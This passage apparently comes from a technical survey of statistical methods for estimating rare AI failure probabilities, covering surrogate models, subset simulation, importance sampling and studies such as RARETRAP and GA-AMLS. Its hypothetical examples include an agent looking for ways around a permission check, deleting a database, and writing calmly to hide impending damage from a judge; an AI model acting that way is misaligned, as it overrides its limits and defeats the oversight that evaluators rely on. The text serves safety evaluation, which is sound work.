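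The running example is also easy because ordinary tasks contain evidence of both failure regions. Clarity determines the value of g on 44% of tasks, and time pressure determines it on the rest. A dozen random runs will almost certainly include some of each, so the surrogate can fit both slopes and extend them to zero. FORM found only one failure region because it started from a single task. If an agent's second way of failing had no effect on its scores until conditions were extreme, the initial runs would contain no sign of it.

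For rarer failures, the population may contain no candidate beyond the boundary for the algorithm to test. With p = 10⁻⁷, a million random tasks contain 0.1 failures on average. Searching the whole input space for the smallest U would not solve this, because U is 0 everywhere on the predicted boundary, including regions so improbable that they contribute almost nothing to p. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* keeps the algorithm but generates the candidates differently, and targets failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. Other versions take their candidates from importance sampling or subset simulation, which later sections explain.

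### Choosing the test that most improves the estimate

U is calculated for each task separately and doesn't measure how much a test would improve the estimate of p. Suppose two tasks both have a time pressure of 3.5 and a U of 0.5, but one has average clarity and the other a clarity of 3. Tasks like the one with average clarity are 90 times as common, so misclassifying them would affect p far more, but U ranks the two equally.

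*Stepwise uncertainty reduction*, which Bect and colleagues introduced, aims directly at p. The next test is

x_next = argmin over x of E[(p̂ − p)² | next test at x],

where p̂ is the estimate after that test. For each candidate x, the evaluator uses the Gaussian process to generate results that the agent might plausibly give, updates the surrogate with each of them, calculates how uncertain p would then be, and averages. The candidate with the lowest average is the next test. This takes much more computation than U, but computation is cheap compared with an agent run that costs hundreds of dollars.

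As in Bayesian quadrature, choosing one test at a time isn't optimal. In principle, the evaluator could plan the whole budget by working backwards from the last test. Bect and colleagues explain that nobody can do this in practice because the best choice depends on every earlier task and result, which amounts to 300 numbers after 100 tests if two parameters describe each task. They leave open whether planning just a few steps ahead would help much.

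The methods in this section use earlier results to choose the next test, which ordinary Bayesian quadrature with a fixed kernel does not do. Those results determine where the surrogate places the boundary, so a near miss will lead to more tests nearby.

Wang and colleagues choose the tests that should reveal the most about the boundary's location because, they note, engineers often want to know which conditions cause failure as well as how likely failure is. A developer who intends to fix an agent might prefer this approach, even if the estimate of p is slightly less precise.

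### A posterior for the failure probability

AK-MCS counts a task as a failure if μ is at or below 0, and ignores σ in the final estimate. A Bayesian estimate uses both. Under the surrogate, the agent fails on input u with probability Φ(−μ(u)/σ(u)), and the posterior mean of p is the average of this over the input distribution:

E[p | data] = ∫ Φ(−μ(u)/σ(u)) φ(u) du,

where φ is the standard normal density.

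For failures caused by time pressure alone, a surrogate that predicts g perfectly on average has μ = 3.5 − u1. If σ is the same everywhere, the integral is Φ(−3.5/√(1 + σ²)). For σ = 0.1 it is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, close to the true 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. For σ = 0.5 it rises to 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, and for σ = 1 to 6.7 × 10⁻³. The estimate rises because tasks just inside the safe region are much more common than tasks beyond the boundary, so being unsure about both groups adds more probability of failure than it removes.

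The posterior variance is harder to calculate, because it depends on how the surrogate's errors at every pair of inputs are related. A population of a million has about 500 billion pairs. Dang and colleagues use an upper bound that needs only one pass through the population:

SD[p | data] ≤ ∫ √(Φ(−μ/σ) Φ(μ/σ)) φ(u) du.

The bound is usually too high. It would be exact if knowing whether the agent fails on one input were enough to know whether it fails on every other input. In the example with σ = 0.5, the bound is 3.8 × 10⁻³, but the standard deviation cannot exceed 2.2 × 10⁻³ however the errors in g are correlated.

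The same formula also determines the next test, which is run where the expression inside the integral is largest. Unlike U, this expression includes φ(u), so it is larger for tasks that are likely to occur as well as uncertain. Testing stops once the bound is below a chosen share of the estimate, such as 10%. To find rare failures, Dang and colleagues spread their candidates evenly over a ball of radius 6 around the average input and weight each candidate by its probability density.

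*Yet another Bayesian active learning reliability analysis method* (Dang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version that replaces the standard deviation with the expected absolute error of p, which is at most 2∫Φ(−μ/σ)Φ(μ/σ)φ(u) du. It starts with ten runs and adds one at a time. The table compares both versions with earlier surrogate methods; its first three rows are from the earlier paper and the other four are from the 2025 one. AK-MCMC is related to AK-MCS but generates its candidates with Markov chains, which can reach much rarer failures.

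| Test problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Runs, earlier method | Runs, Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch function | 2 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 109 (AK-MCS) | 44 |
| Four-branch, rarer failures | 2 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 146 (AK-MCMC) | 54 |
| Oscillator | 6 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 121 (AK-MCMC) | 26 |
| Four-branch, rarest failures | 2 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 195 (AK-MCMC) | 34 |
| I-beam | 8 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 390 (AK-MCMC) | 37 |
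| Roof-like truss of 56 bars | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 465 (AK-MCMC) | 26 |
| Turbine blade | 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 232 (AK-MCMC) | 23 |

The Bayesian estimates were within 4% of the reference value on average and varied by 2% to 6% between repetitions. The turbine blade's reference value comes from a closely related method, so that row shows agreement between methods more than accuracy. The reference value for the rarest four-branch failures took a trillion evaluations of the formula.

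The savings are large, but 26 runs of a truss model do not contain enough failures to measure a probability of 1 in 20 million directly. The method works because a truss bends gradually as the load increases, so a smooth Gaussian process can follow the trend to the breaking point. Most of the precision therefore comes from the prior, as it does with ProEval.

Choosing tests in batches can also save time. For the most common four-branch failures, AK-MCS needed about 98 rounds of testing. The Bayesian method with 20 tests per batch needed only four, although its total rose from 44 runs to 71. With an agent that takes 82 minutes per run, as the slowest one in Video2World did, this would cut testing time from five and a half days to five and a half hours.

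Other work quantifies the uncertainty in the estimate. *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes (2023)* uses the surrogate's predictions to derive intervals for p, and these intervals are valid if the Gaussian process describes g well. *AK-MCS-C2*, by Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, adds conformal prediction, which guarantees how often prediction errors stay within stated limits without assuming a particular distribution. Such guarantees usually hold on average over inputs, so a surrogate can be right about 95% of tasks and still be wrong about the one in 2,900 on which the agent fails.

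### What an AI system would need to have in common with a truss

The tests in the table use formulas and simulated structures, so they don't show how well these methods would estimate the frequency of catastrophic behaviour in a frontier model. Whether a few dozen runs could be enough for an AI agent depends on how its limit-state function behaves.

Most importantly, g has to be a graded score that changes smoothly with the input. Bect and colleagues assume a continuous function. Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that FORM needs the slope of g. Judges of AI outputs often give one of a few fixed scores. If an evaluator changes a task slightly, the score usually stays the same, which looks like a slope of zero, and occasionally jumps by a whole level. The prompts that Eshra and colleagues generated from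 random vectors have this problem too.

The score must also reflect danger well before the failure. Many severity scales give the lowest score to every harmless run, including those that only just avoided a catastrophe. Suppose the judge in the running example could not distinguish between values of g above 1. Only about 1% of tasks, or three in 300 random runs, would then get a distinctive score, and the surrogate would be fitted to a surface that is flat almost everywhere. Scoring intermediate steps could help, for example by recording whether the agent looked for ways around a permission check. But these scores are useful only if the same tendency produces both the near misses and the catastrophe. An agent that deletes a database because it misreads one unusual file name may show no warning signs on other tasks.

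The behaviour should also depend on few parameters. Bect and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of ten initial tests per input dimension. With 30 parameters, that would use all 300 tests before the adaptive search began, and the 200-dimensional prompt vectors would need 2,000 initial tests. Distances also become misleading in 200 dimensions. A random vector of 200 standard normal numbers is almost always about 14 units from the origin. A design point at a distance of 3.5 is the failing point with the highest probability density, but practically no real input is that close to the origin.

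Engineering models often have many inputs but depend mainly on a few combinations of them. Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method with application to rare event*, write this as g(x) ≈ h(Wᵀx), where W reduces the d inputs to r combinations and r is much smaller than d. They find the important combinations from the slopes of a fitted Gaussian process, refit the Gaussian process in the new coordinates, and repeat. Errors from a poor initial fit can carry over into later rounds. An agent's failures might have this structure, for instance if they depended mainly on an overall level of pressure. The evaluator would need evidence that the same combinations matter for rare failures as for ordinary behaviour.

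Finally, the same input should give the same result. Bect and colleagues explicitly exclude random simulators. If an agent samples its tokens at random, the boundary for its average score gives the wrong failure probability. Suppose random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to g in the running example. The average score crosses zero in the same places as before, so a perfect map of that boundary still gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The true failure probability is now 1.3 × 10⁻³, about four times as high, because the agent sometimes fails on tasks that it handles safely on average. The evaluator can correct for this by including the random variation in the integral, but must know how large the variation is near the boundary and whether extreme results are as rare as a normal distribution implies.

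An evaluator can check some of these conditions before relying on the estimate. The evaluator can run a few tasks several times to measure the random variation, and run pairs of nearly identical tasks to see how smoothly the score changes. To test the surrogate, the evaluator can fit it without some of the completed runs and then use it to predict their scores. But these checks are most informative about tasks like the ones the agent has already done, so a surrogate that passes them may still be wrong about the rare tasks that determine p.

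## Subset simulation: reaching rare events in stages

Surrogate methods can estimate a tiny probability from a few dozen runs, but only if the limit-state function g is smooth and depends on few parameters. Subset simulation needs no surrogate and can handle hundreds of input dimensions, but it usually takes thousands of runs. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published it in 2001. According to *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015), they developed it to estimate the reliability of structures such as tall buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes.

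A task on which the agent nearly fails is a better starting point for finding failures than an average task. The evaluator takes the tasks with the lowest g from a random sample, searches near them for tasks with even lower g, and repeats this until some tasks fail. Automated red teaming can work similarly, but subset simulation also measures how rare each stage is, so it produces an estimate of p as well as a collection of failures.

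### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Let F be the set of failing inputs, and let F₁, F₂, …, F_L be larger sets that all contain F, each lying inside the one before. Then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_L).

Zuev illustrates this with coin flips. The chance of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, but it is the product of 20 probabilities of ½, and a few flips are enough to estimate each one.

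For an agent, F₁ could be all tasks with g at or below some threshold b₁, F₂ all tasks with g at or below a lower threshold b₂, and so on down to 0. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which thresholds give convenient probabilities, so the algorithm takes them from the data:

1. Draw n tasks from the input distribution, run the agent on each and record g.
2. Set the threshold so that exactly a tenth of the tasks lie below it. The estimate of this factor is then 0.1 by construction.
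3. Use the tasks below the threshold as *seeds*. From each seed, generate a chain of nine more tasks that all stay below the threshold. Seeds and new tasks together make a new population of n.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the population fails.
5. Estimate p as 0.1^L times the share of failures in the last population, where L is the number of thresholds.

Step 3 uses a *Markov chain*, in which each task is a random modification of the one before. Suppose the threshold is 1.01 and the current task in the running example has a time pressure of 2.7 and a clarity of 0.4, so that g is 0.8. The algorithm proposes a small random change to each parameter separately. It always accepts a change towards more common values, and accepts a change towards rarer values with a probability equal to the new value's density divided by the old value's. For a change in time pressure from 2.7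 to 2.9, that probability is 57%. The evaluator then runs the agent on the resulting task and adds that task to the chain if g is at most 1.01, or adds the current task again if not.

These rules produce tasks in the same proportions as the input distribution restricted to g ≤ 1.01. The seeds already follow that distribution, so the chains need no warm-up. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) recommends a step size at which 30% to 50% of candidate tasks meet the threshold. Smaller steps produce near-copies of the seed, and larger ones mostly produce tasks above the threshold.

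Statisticians also call the method *adaptive multilevel splitting*. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as the same method and notes that the variance is lowest when all the factors are about equal. Zuev and colleagues calculate that the best value for each factor is about 0.2, but anything from 0.1 to 0.3 works nearly as well.

### The error, and the cost for the running example

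With 1,000 tasks in each population, the algorithm would typically go through four levels in the running example.

| Population | New runs | Next threshold on g | Share at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 1,000 | 1.96 | 0.1 |
| Tasks with g ≤ 1.96 | 900 | 1.01 | 0.1 |
| Tasks with g ≤ 1.01 | 900 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| Tasks with g ≤ 0.29 | 900 | 0 (failure) | 0.34 |

The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.34 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 runs. Chance moves the thresholds and the final share from one attempt to the next. The relative error δ of the estimate is approximately

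δ² ≈ Σ (1 − pⱼ)(1 + γⱼ) / (n pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the factor at level j. The term γⱼ measures how strongly the tasks within a chain resemble one another, and is 0 for the first population, which is an ordinary random sample. If γ were 0 throughout, the three factors of 0.1 would contribute 0.009 each and the last factor 0.002, giving a relative error of 0.17. For 3,700 tasks drawn at random, it would be 0.89.

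Samples in the same chain are correlated, which makes the real error larger than a formula that ignores this correlation predicts. Zuev and colleagues repeated subset simulation 50 times on a problem with 1,000 input dimensions, p = 10⁻³ and 1,000 samples per level. The formula gives a relative error of 0.16, but the relative spread of the estimates was 0.28. A similar correlation in the running example would raise the error from 0.17 to about 0.3.

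The same paper develops a Bayesian version that produces a posterior distribution for p from a single attempt. It treats the samples within a chain as independent, so its posterior is too narrow. For a six-storey steel frame in an earthquake, with 500 samples per level, the posterior had a relative standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.30 across the estimates from repeated attempts.

Subset simulation helps most when failures are very rare. The number of runs needed for a given relative error grows as (ln p)², where p is the failure probability, while for plain sampling it grows as 1/p. In one of Zuev's examples, 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰. For a deployment of a million inputs, a developer would need a failure probability of 1 in 100 million. At that probability, 7,300 runs would give a relative error of 0.27 before accounting for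 correlation between samples. Plain sampling would need about 1.4 billion runs for the same accuracy.

But 3,700 runs are too many for an expensive agent, since at $466 each they would cost $1.7 million. To stay within 300 runs, the evaluator has to reduce each population to 80 tasks, which takes 296 runs in total. The relative error is then 0.60 if correlation is ignored and about 1 if it is included, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Using factors of 0.2 instead of 0.1 only lowers the 0.60 to 0.53. The estimate is still far more informative than 300 clean random runs, which give an upper bound 29 times the true value.

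The runs in a chain also have to be done one after another, because each task depends on the previous one. Even if the evaluator runs all the chains in parallel, the running example requires 28 rounds of testing, or about 38 hours for an agent that takes 82 minutes per run.

Small populations cause a further problem when there are several failure regions, because all the chains can end up in the same one. With populations of 80, only eight seeds start each level. At each threshold in the running example, there is a roughly 1.5% to 4% chance that all eight come from the region with high time pressure, and a higher chance if several seeds come from the same chain. Chains that start there are very unlikely to reach the other region, because tasks between the two have g above the threshold.

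Even if the unclear instructions dropped out at the first threshold, the estimate of p in this case would be only about 10% too high on average, because both regions shrink at nearly the same rate as the threshold falls. But the evaluator would never learn that unclear instructions are dangerous. If the lost region had shrunk more slowly than the other, the estimate could be far too low.

### RARETRAP: runaway responses in 12 language models

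Eshra and colleagues' RARETRAP framework is the most direct application of subset simulation to language models. It turns 200 standard normal numbers into a 40-token prompt, as described earlier, so the Markov chains can move through prompts as they would through loads and material strengths. It only requires sending prompts and reading responses, so it also works on models that are accessible only through an interface.

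The framework measures two behaviours:

- *Over-generation* means a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The severity score is the length of the response.
- *Degenerate repetition* means that a response repeats itself almost completely. The score is 1 minus the product of three shares, namely the shares of distinct two-token, three-token and four-token sequences in the response. A score of 0.99 or more counts as failure.

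Both behaviours waste money and computing time, but neither is catastrophic. They are also unusually easy to score, because a program can count tokens exactly and no judge has to decide whether a response is harmful.

Eshra and colleagues begin each estimate with 200 random prompts. If at least 20 produce the behaviour, they report that share and stop. Otherwise, they extend the sample to 1,000 and continue with subset simulation, which uses 900 new prompts for each further level. They made 40 estimates for ten open-weight models, covering both behaviours, and three estimates of over-generation for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows some of the over-generation results.

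| Model tested | Model supplying the embeddings | Prompts used | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 200 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | itself | 200 | 0.55 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 2,800 | 9.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 2,800 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3-0.6B | 2,800 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,900 | 1.3 × 10⁻² |
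| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 3,700 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Estimating the probability of rare behaviour took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts. The "as few as 200 evaluations" in the paper's abstract applies only to 16 cases in which the behaviour occurred on more than a tenth of prompts and Eshra and colleagues simply counted it. The last row has the same budget and almost the same probability as the running example, so its relative error is probably at least 0.17 and more likely around 0.3.

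The two frontier models sampled their tokens at random, so the same prompt could give responses of different lengths. This doesn't invalidate the estimates, because each prompt in a chain keeps the score from its first run, which in effect makes the random draw one more input. For GPT-5.4, nearly all of the responses that reached the limit contained no visible text, because hidden reasoning had used all the allowed tokens.

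To check the method, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times on each of four configurations and compared the results with plain sampling. The average estimate was inside the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling in all four cases, as were most of the individual estimates. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for behaviour much rarer than these comparisons cover.

The runs with a higher limit for over-generation provide another check. Any response that reaches 100,000 tokens has also reached 20,000, so reaching the higher limit cannot be more probable. Yet the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 with Qwen3-0.6B embeddings was 1.5 × 10⁻² at the higher limit and 9.3 × 10⁻³ at the lower one. For Qwen3-14B, the estimate for 32,768 tokens was almost twice the estimate for 20,000. These reversals must come from random error or from a new draw of the random matrices in the recipe. Either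 way, a single estimate can easily be off by a factor of two.

Changes to the prompt distribution matter even more. When Eshra and colleagues took the embeddings for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from Qwen3-0.6B instead of from Nemotron itself, the estimate fell 59-fold. For Qwen3-14B with embeddings from Qwen3-0.6B, the probability of over-generation was 1.0 × 10⁻² with 20-token prompts and 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ with 80-token prompts. Because p depends on the input distribution, these figures estimate different quantities, and the differences between them are not errors.

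### Splitting inside the model

RARETRAP moves through prompts in jumps, because swapping one token can change a response completely. GA-AMLS, the method in Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), avoids these jumps by working on *activations* instead of prompts. Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output.

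The rare event here is that an input drawn from a given distribution makes one particular token, the target, the model's most probable next token. Just before its last step, the model reduces the input to a vector of 512 numbers. From this vector it computes a *logit*, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. GA-AMLS scores each input by the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. This score is negative on ordinary inputs, changes continuously with the vector and reaches 0 when the target token becomes the most probable.

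The algorithm first runs the model on ordinary inputs and collects their vectors. It rescales these to remove correlations and fits a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t, to each coordinate. It then applies multilevel splitting to this fitted distribution, using the distribution's slope to guide the Markov chains. This stage requires no new prompts, and calculating a score requires running only the last step of the network.

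Parulekar and Liu tested three small models, with one, two and four layers. For eight input distributions, they tried to estimate the probabilities of 256 tokens that each occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton had already measured the true values by running the models on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Wu and Hilton's prompt-search methods often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned 0. Their activation-based method never returned 0, but it tended to overestimate.

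GA-AMLS was more accurate than that method for all three models when errors in both directions counted equally on a logarithmic scale, but it was less accurate when underestimates counted much more heavily. An evaluator worried about a catastrophe might therefore prefer the method that overestimates. GA-AMLS estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

Unlike subset simulation on prompts, this approach samples from a fitted distribution, so its Markov chains may reach vectors that no real prompt would produce. Drawing more samples does not correct a poor fit. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal inputs, to a poor fit in the tails of the distribution. In their tuning experiments, replacing Student's t with a normal distribution made the median error about five times as large.

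The method also needs access to the model's internals, and the event has to be visible in a single output token. An agent's decision to delete a database usually involves many tokens and several tool calls.

### Splitting a response while the model writes it

For longer outputs, an evaluator can apply splitting to the response itself. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from physical simulation to estimate how often one fixed prompt leads to a harmful response, written earlier as r(x).

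Suppose the model starts 100 responses to the same prompt, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the algorithm sorts the unfinished responses into four groups by how likely they seem to turn harmful, and allots 25 places to each group. If only two responses fall in the group most likely to turn harmful, their total weight is 0.02, and the algorithm replaces them with 25 copies that each have a weight of 0.0008. It cuts larger groups to 25 responses and raises the weights of those that remain, so that each group's total stays the same. The model then continues all 100 responses, and the algorithm regroups them every few tokens. The estimated probability of a harmful response is the total weight of the responses that end up harmful.

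Since next tokens are always sampled from the model and each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, though a bad grouping makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues tried several groupings on a small story-writing model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. They used 14,336 samples per estimate and repeated each estimate 40 times.

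| How the algorithm groups unfinished stories | Error of the average estimate | Samples saved compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 73% | none (needs 5.6 times as many) |
| By the toxicity score so far | 50% | none (needs 2.6 times as many) |
| By the model's internal state, then by toxicity | 1% to 4% | up to 54% |

Toxicity scores did worse than plain sampling because the opening words of a story are rarely toxic, even if the story turns toxic later. The model's internal state at that point apparently contains more information about what will follow.

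The errors in the middle column make the difference look larger than it is. They describe averages over 40 estimates, and even with the better groupings a single estimate had a standard deviation of at least 1.6 times the true probability. The reference value is also uncertain, because it comes from about a million ordinary samples with only around 13 toxic stories among them. An error of 1% is therefore partly luck. The last column is a better measure, and by that measure the method at best halves the amount of testing needed.

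Liu and colleagues also tested requests for harmful content on larger models. For each of three requests to Llama-3.1-8B, they drew 10,000 ordinary samples, which put the probability of a harmful answer between 0.25% and 3.8%. Such answers are common enough to count directly, so these results served as reference values. The average of five subset simulation estimates was off by 14% to 26%.

The method's stored responses can be reused when the definition of harm changes. In another story-writing test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about seven times as common. With the best groupings, the stored responses still gave an estimate within about 2% of the reference. Two methods that sample from a deliberately biased model gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples concentrated on the original event.

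*SCARCE* (2026) applies the same family of methods to jailbreaks, with intermediate events that also come from the data.

### The path to the failure

Subset simulation and GA-AMLS discard the samples with the lowest severity scores at every stage and search only around the rest. They can find a failure region only if inputs on the way to it already have unusually high severity scores, or equivalently a low g. Otherwise, they discard those inputs along with the safe ones. The method of Liu and colleagues keeps some responses from every group, but it improves efficiency only if the unfinished responses contain some sign of which will turn harmful.

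Runaway responses provide such a path. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 with Qwen3-0.6B embeddings, the median response length was 375 tokens in the first population. Among newly accepted responses, the median rose to 739 tokens in the second population and reached the cap of 20,003 in the third. The first two thresholds were 637 and 1,267 tokens, and the next was 20,000, because a response that failed to end usually ran to the limit. The algorithm could cross that gap because about 93% of the prompts in the last population produced runaway responses, and it would not have crossed it if only one in 10,000 had.

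The running example also provides a path, because g falls steadily as instructions become less clear. Suppose instead that clarity has no effect on g until it drops to 3.7 standard deviations below average, where the agent suddenly fails. The true failure probability is still 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Subset simulation would move towards higher time pressure at each threshold, while clarity kept its ordinary distribution. With 296 runs, there is a 97% chance that none has instructions unclear enough to cause the sudden failure. The estimate would then centre on 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, the probability of failure from time pressure alone, and nothing in the results would show that a third of the failures were missing.

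A misleading score is worse than one that stays flat. Suppose a judge rates an agent's runs by how alarming its messages sound, but the agent writes calmly when it is about to do serious damage. Each stage would then remove the calm runs and move the search further from the failure.

Scores with only a few possible values cause another error. Suppose the threshold falls on a score that many runs share, so that 30% of the population is at or beyond it. The algorithm still records a factor of 0.1, which makes the estimate three times too low. Walter (2015) shows in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* that the standard estimator is not consistent in such cases, so it may not approach the true value however many samples are added. Walter also derives three corrected versions that remain unbiased, but RARETRAP does not use a correction.

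Ties can also stop the search from making progress. In one of Eshra and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-14B, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens. The run used 5,500 prompts over six levels, and they reported no estimate. In the extreme case, every safe run gets the same score, for example because the judge records only whether the agent deleted the database. The first threshold then can't separate the safe runs that came closer to failure from the rest. A corrected estimator would record a factor of 1 instead of 0.1, but the evaluator would still have to draw tasks at random and wait for a failure.

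## Importance sampling and extrapolation from the observed tail

Subset simulation uses most of its runs to find the failures. An evaluator who already has a good idea where the failures lie needs fewer runs by starting there. In *importance sampling*, the evaluator draws tests from a *proposal distribution* q, under which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference between q and the real input distribution f.

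### Reweighting the failures

The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral for p:

p = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] f(x) dx = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] w(x) q(x) dx, where w(x) = f(x)/q(x).

The evaluator draws n inputs from q, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by n. The same kind of weight carries an estimate from one input distribution to another, but here the evaluator chooses the distribution to test on. The estimate is correct on average if q gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under f. Its variance is

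(1/n) [∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] f(x)²/q(x) dx − p²].

The integral becomes large if some failing inputs are much rarer under q than under f. It is smallest for the ideal proposal, q*(x) = 1[g(x) ≤ 0] f(x)/p, which is the input distribution restricted to failures. Every draw from q* fails and has weight p, so a single run would give the exact answer. But to construct q*, the evaluator would need to know p and which inputs fail.

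With any other proposal the weights are uneven, and a few failures may account for most of the estimate. The *effective sample size* measures this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where the sums run over the failing draws. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of failures. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. The estimated relative standard error is √(1/n_eff − 1/n). (Some papers calculate n_eff over all draws, which measures how well q covers the whole input distribution rather than the failures.)

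### A missed region in the running example

The first-order reliability method found the boundary at a time pressure of 3.5 in six runs. The evaluator could centre a proposal there, changing the mean time pressure from 0 to 3.5 and leaving the distribution of clarity unchanged. The weight of a task would then be exp(6.125 − 3.5u1), or 0.0022 at the boundary. About 150 of 300 draws fail, and these failures have an effective sample size of 61. The estimate is typically 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of 11%. Its 95% interval, from about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, excludes the true value of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

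The estimate leaves out the tasks that fail because their instructions are unclear. There is only about a 3% chance that any of the 300 draws has a clarity below −3.7. Even such a draw would rarely help, because its time pressure would probably be near 3.5, which would make its weight tiny. Most failures from unclear instructions happen at ordinary time pressure. A draw with unclear enough instructions and below-average time pressure occurs about once in 40 million draws. Its weight is at least 457, so one such draw would raise the 300-run estimate to at least 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. The estimator is unbiased only because, over an enormous number of repetitions, these overestimates offset the estimates that are too low.

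An evaluator who knows about both regions can take half of the draws from a proposal centred on each. The weight of each draw is then f divided by the density of the whole mixture.

| Proposal, 300 runs | Typical estimate | Relative standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on high time pressure | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 11% | 61 |
| Half on high time pressure, half on unclear instructions | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% | 53 |

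The mixture gives an estimate as precise as one from about 190,000 random runs. But the proposal that misses a third of the failures has the smaller standard error and the larger effective sample size, so an evaluator could not tell from either statistic that it misses them.

A common precaution is to take some of the draws, say a tenth, from the input distribution itself. No weight can then exceed 10. But the chance of a draw with sufficiently unclear instructions is still only 3%. One such failure at average time pressure would raise the estimate to about 0.03, a hundred times the true value, which would at least alert the evaluator that something was wrong.

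### Small transformers with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on the small transformers that Parulekar and Liu later reused. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's first choice. Each method could make about 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to be of much use at true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The inputs were artificial strings of independently drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, so f was easy to calculate, which it isn't for real prompts.

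Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the token. Both use a proposal of the form

q(x) ∝ f(x) exp(s(x)/T),

where s(x) measures how strongly the input favours the target token and the constant T sets how far q departs from f. One method treats each position in the input separately and adds up the contributions. The other scores the input as a whole and draws from q with a Markov chain that changes one token at a time.

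The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target token. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. The other splits each activation vector into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, and assumes the two are independent. It then combines every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 observed vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target token.

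Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an error at 10⁻⁹ counts as much as one at 10⁻⁵. Underestimates cost more than overestimates, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table shows averages over eight input distributions.

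| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, whole input | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching was better than extrapolating at every model size. The search that treats positions separately got worse as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the best result for the four-layer model, a loss of 1.48, was not very precise. A method would get the same loss if every estimate were 11 times too high, or nearly four times too low.

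These losses are also lower than an evaluator could expect in practice. The loss is infinite for an estimate of 0, which the search methods often gave, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that a real evaluator has no true probabilities to fit. They designed a loss that stays finite at 0, with a parameter that sets how much more it penalises underestimates than overestimates, and compared the methods without the adjustment. When the two kinds of error counted about equally, recombining activations and Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method tied for first on the two-layer model, ahead of both search methods. The search methods' advantage therefore depended partly on the adjustment.

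*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) moves from single tokens to whole texts. It keeps the prompt fixed and uses a Markov chain that repeatedly proposes edits to the model's completion and accepts only some of them. The paper also describes importance sampling from a mixture of proposals, which physicists call umbrella sampling. Its experiments look at how readable a small model's stories are, rather than whether they are harmful.

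### Harmful answers to a fixed request

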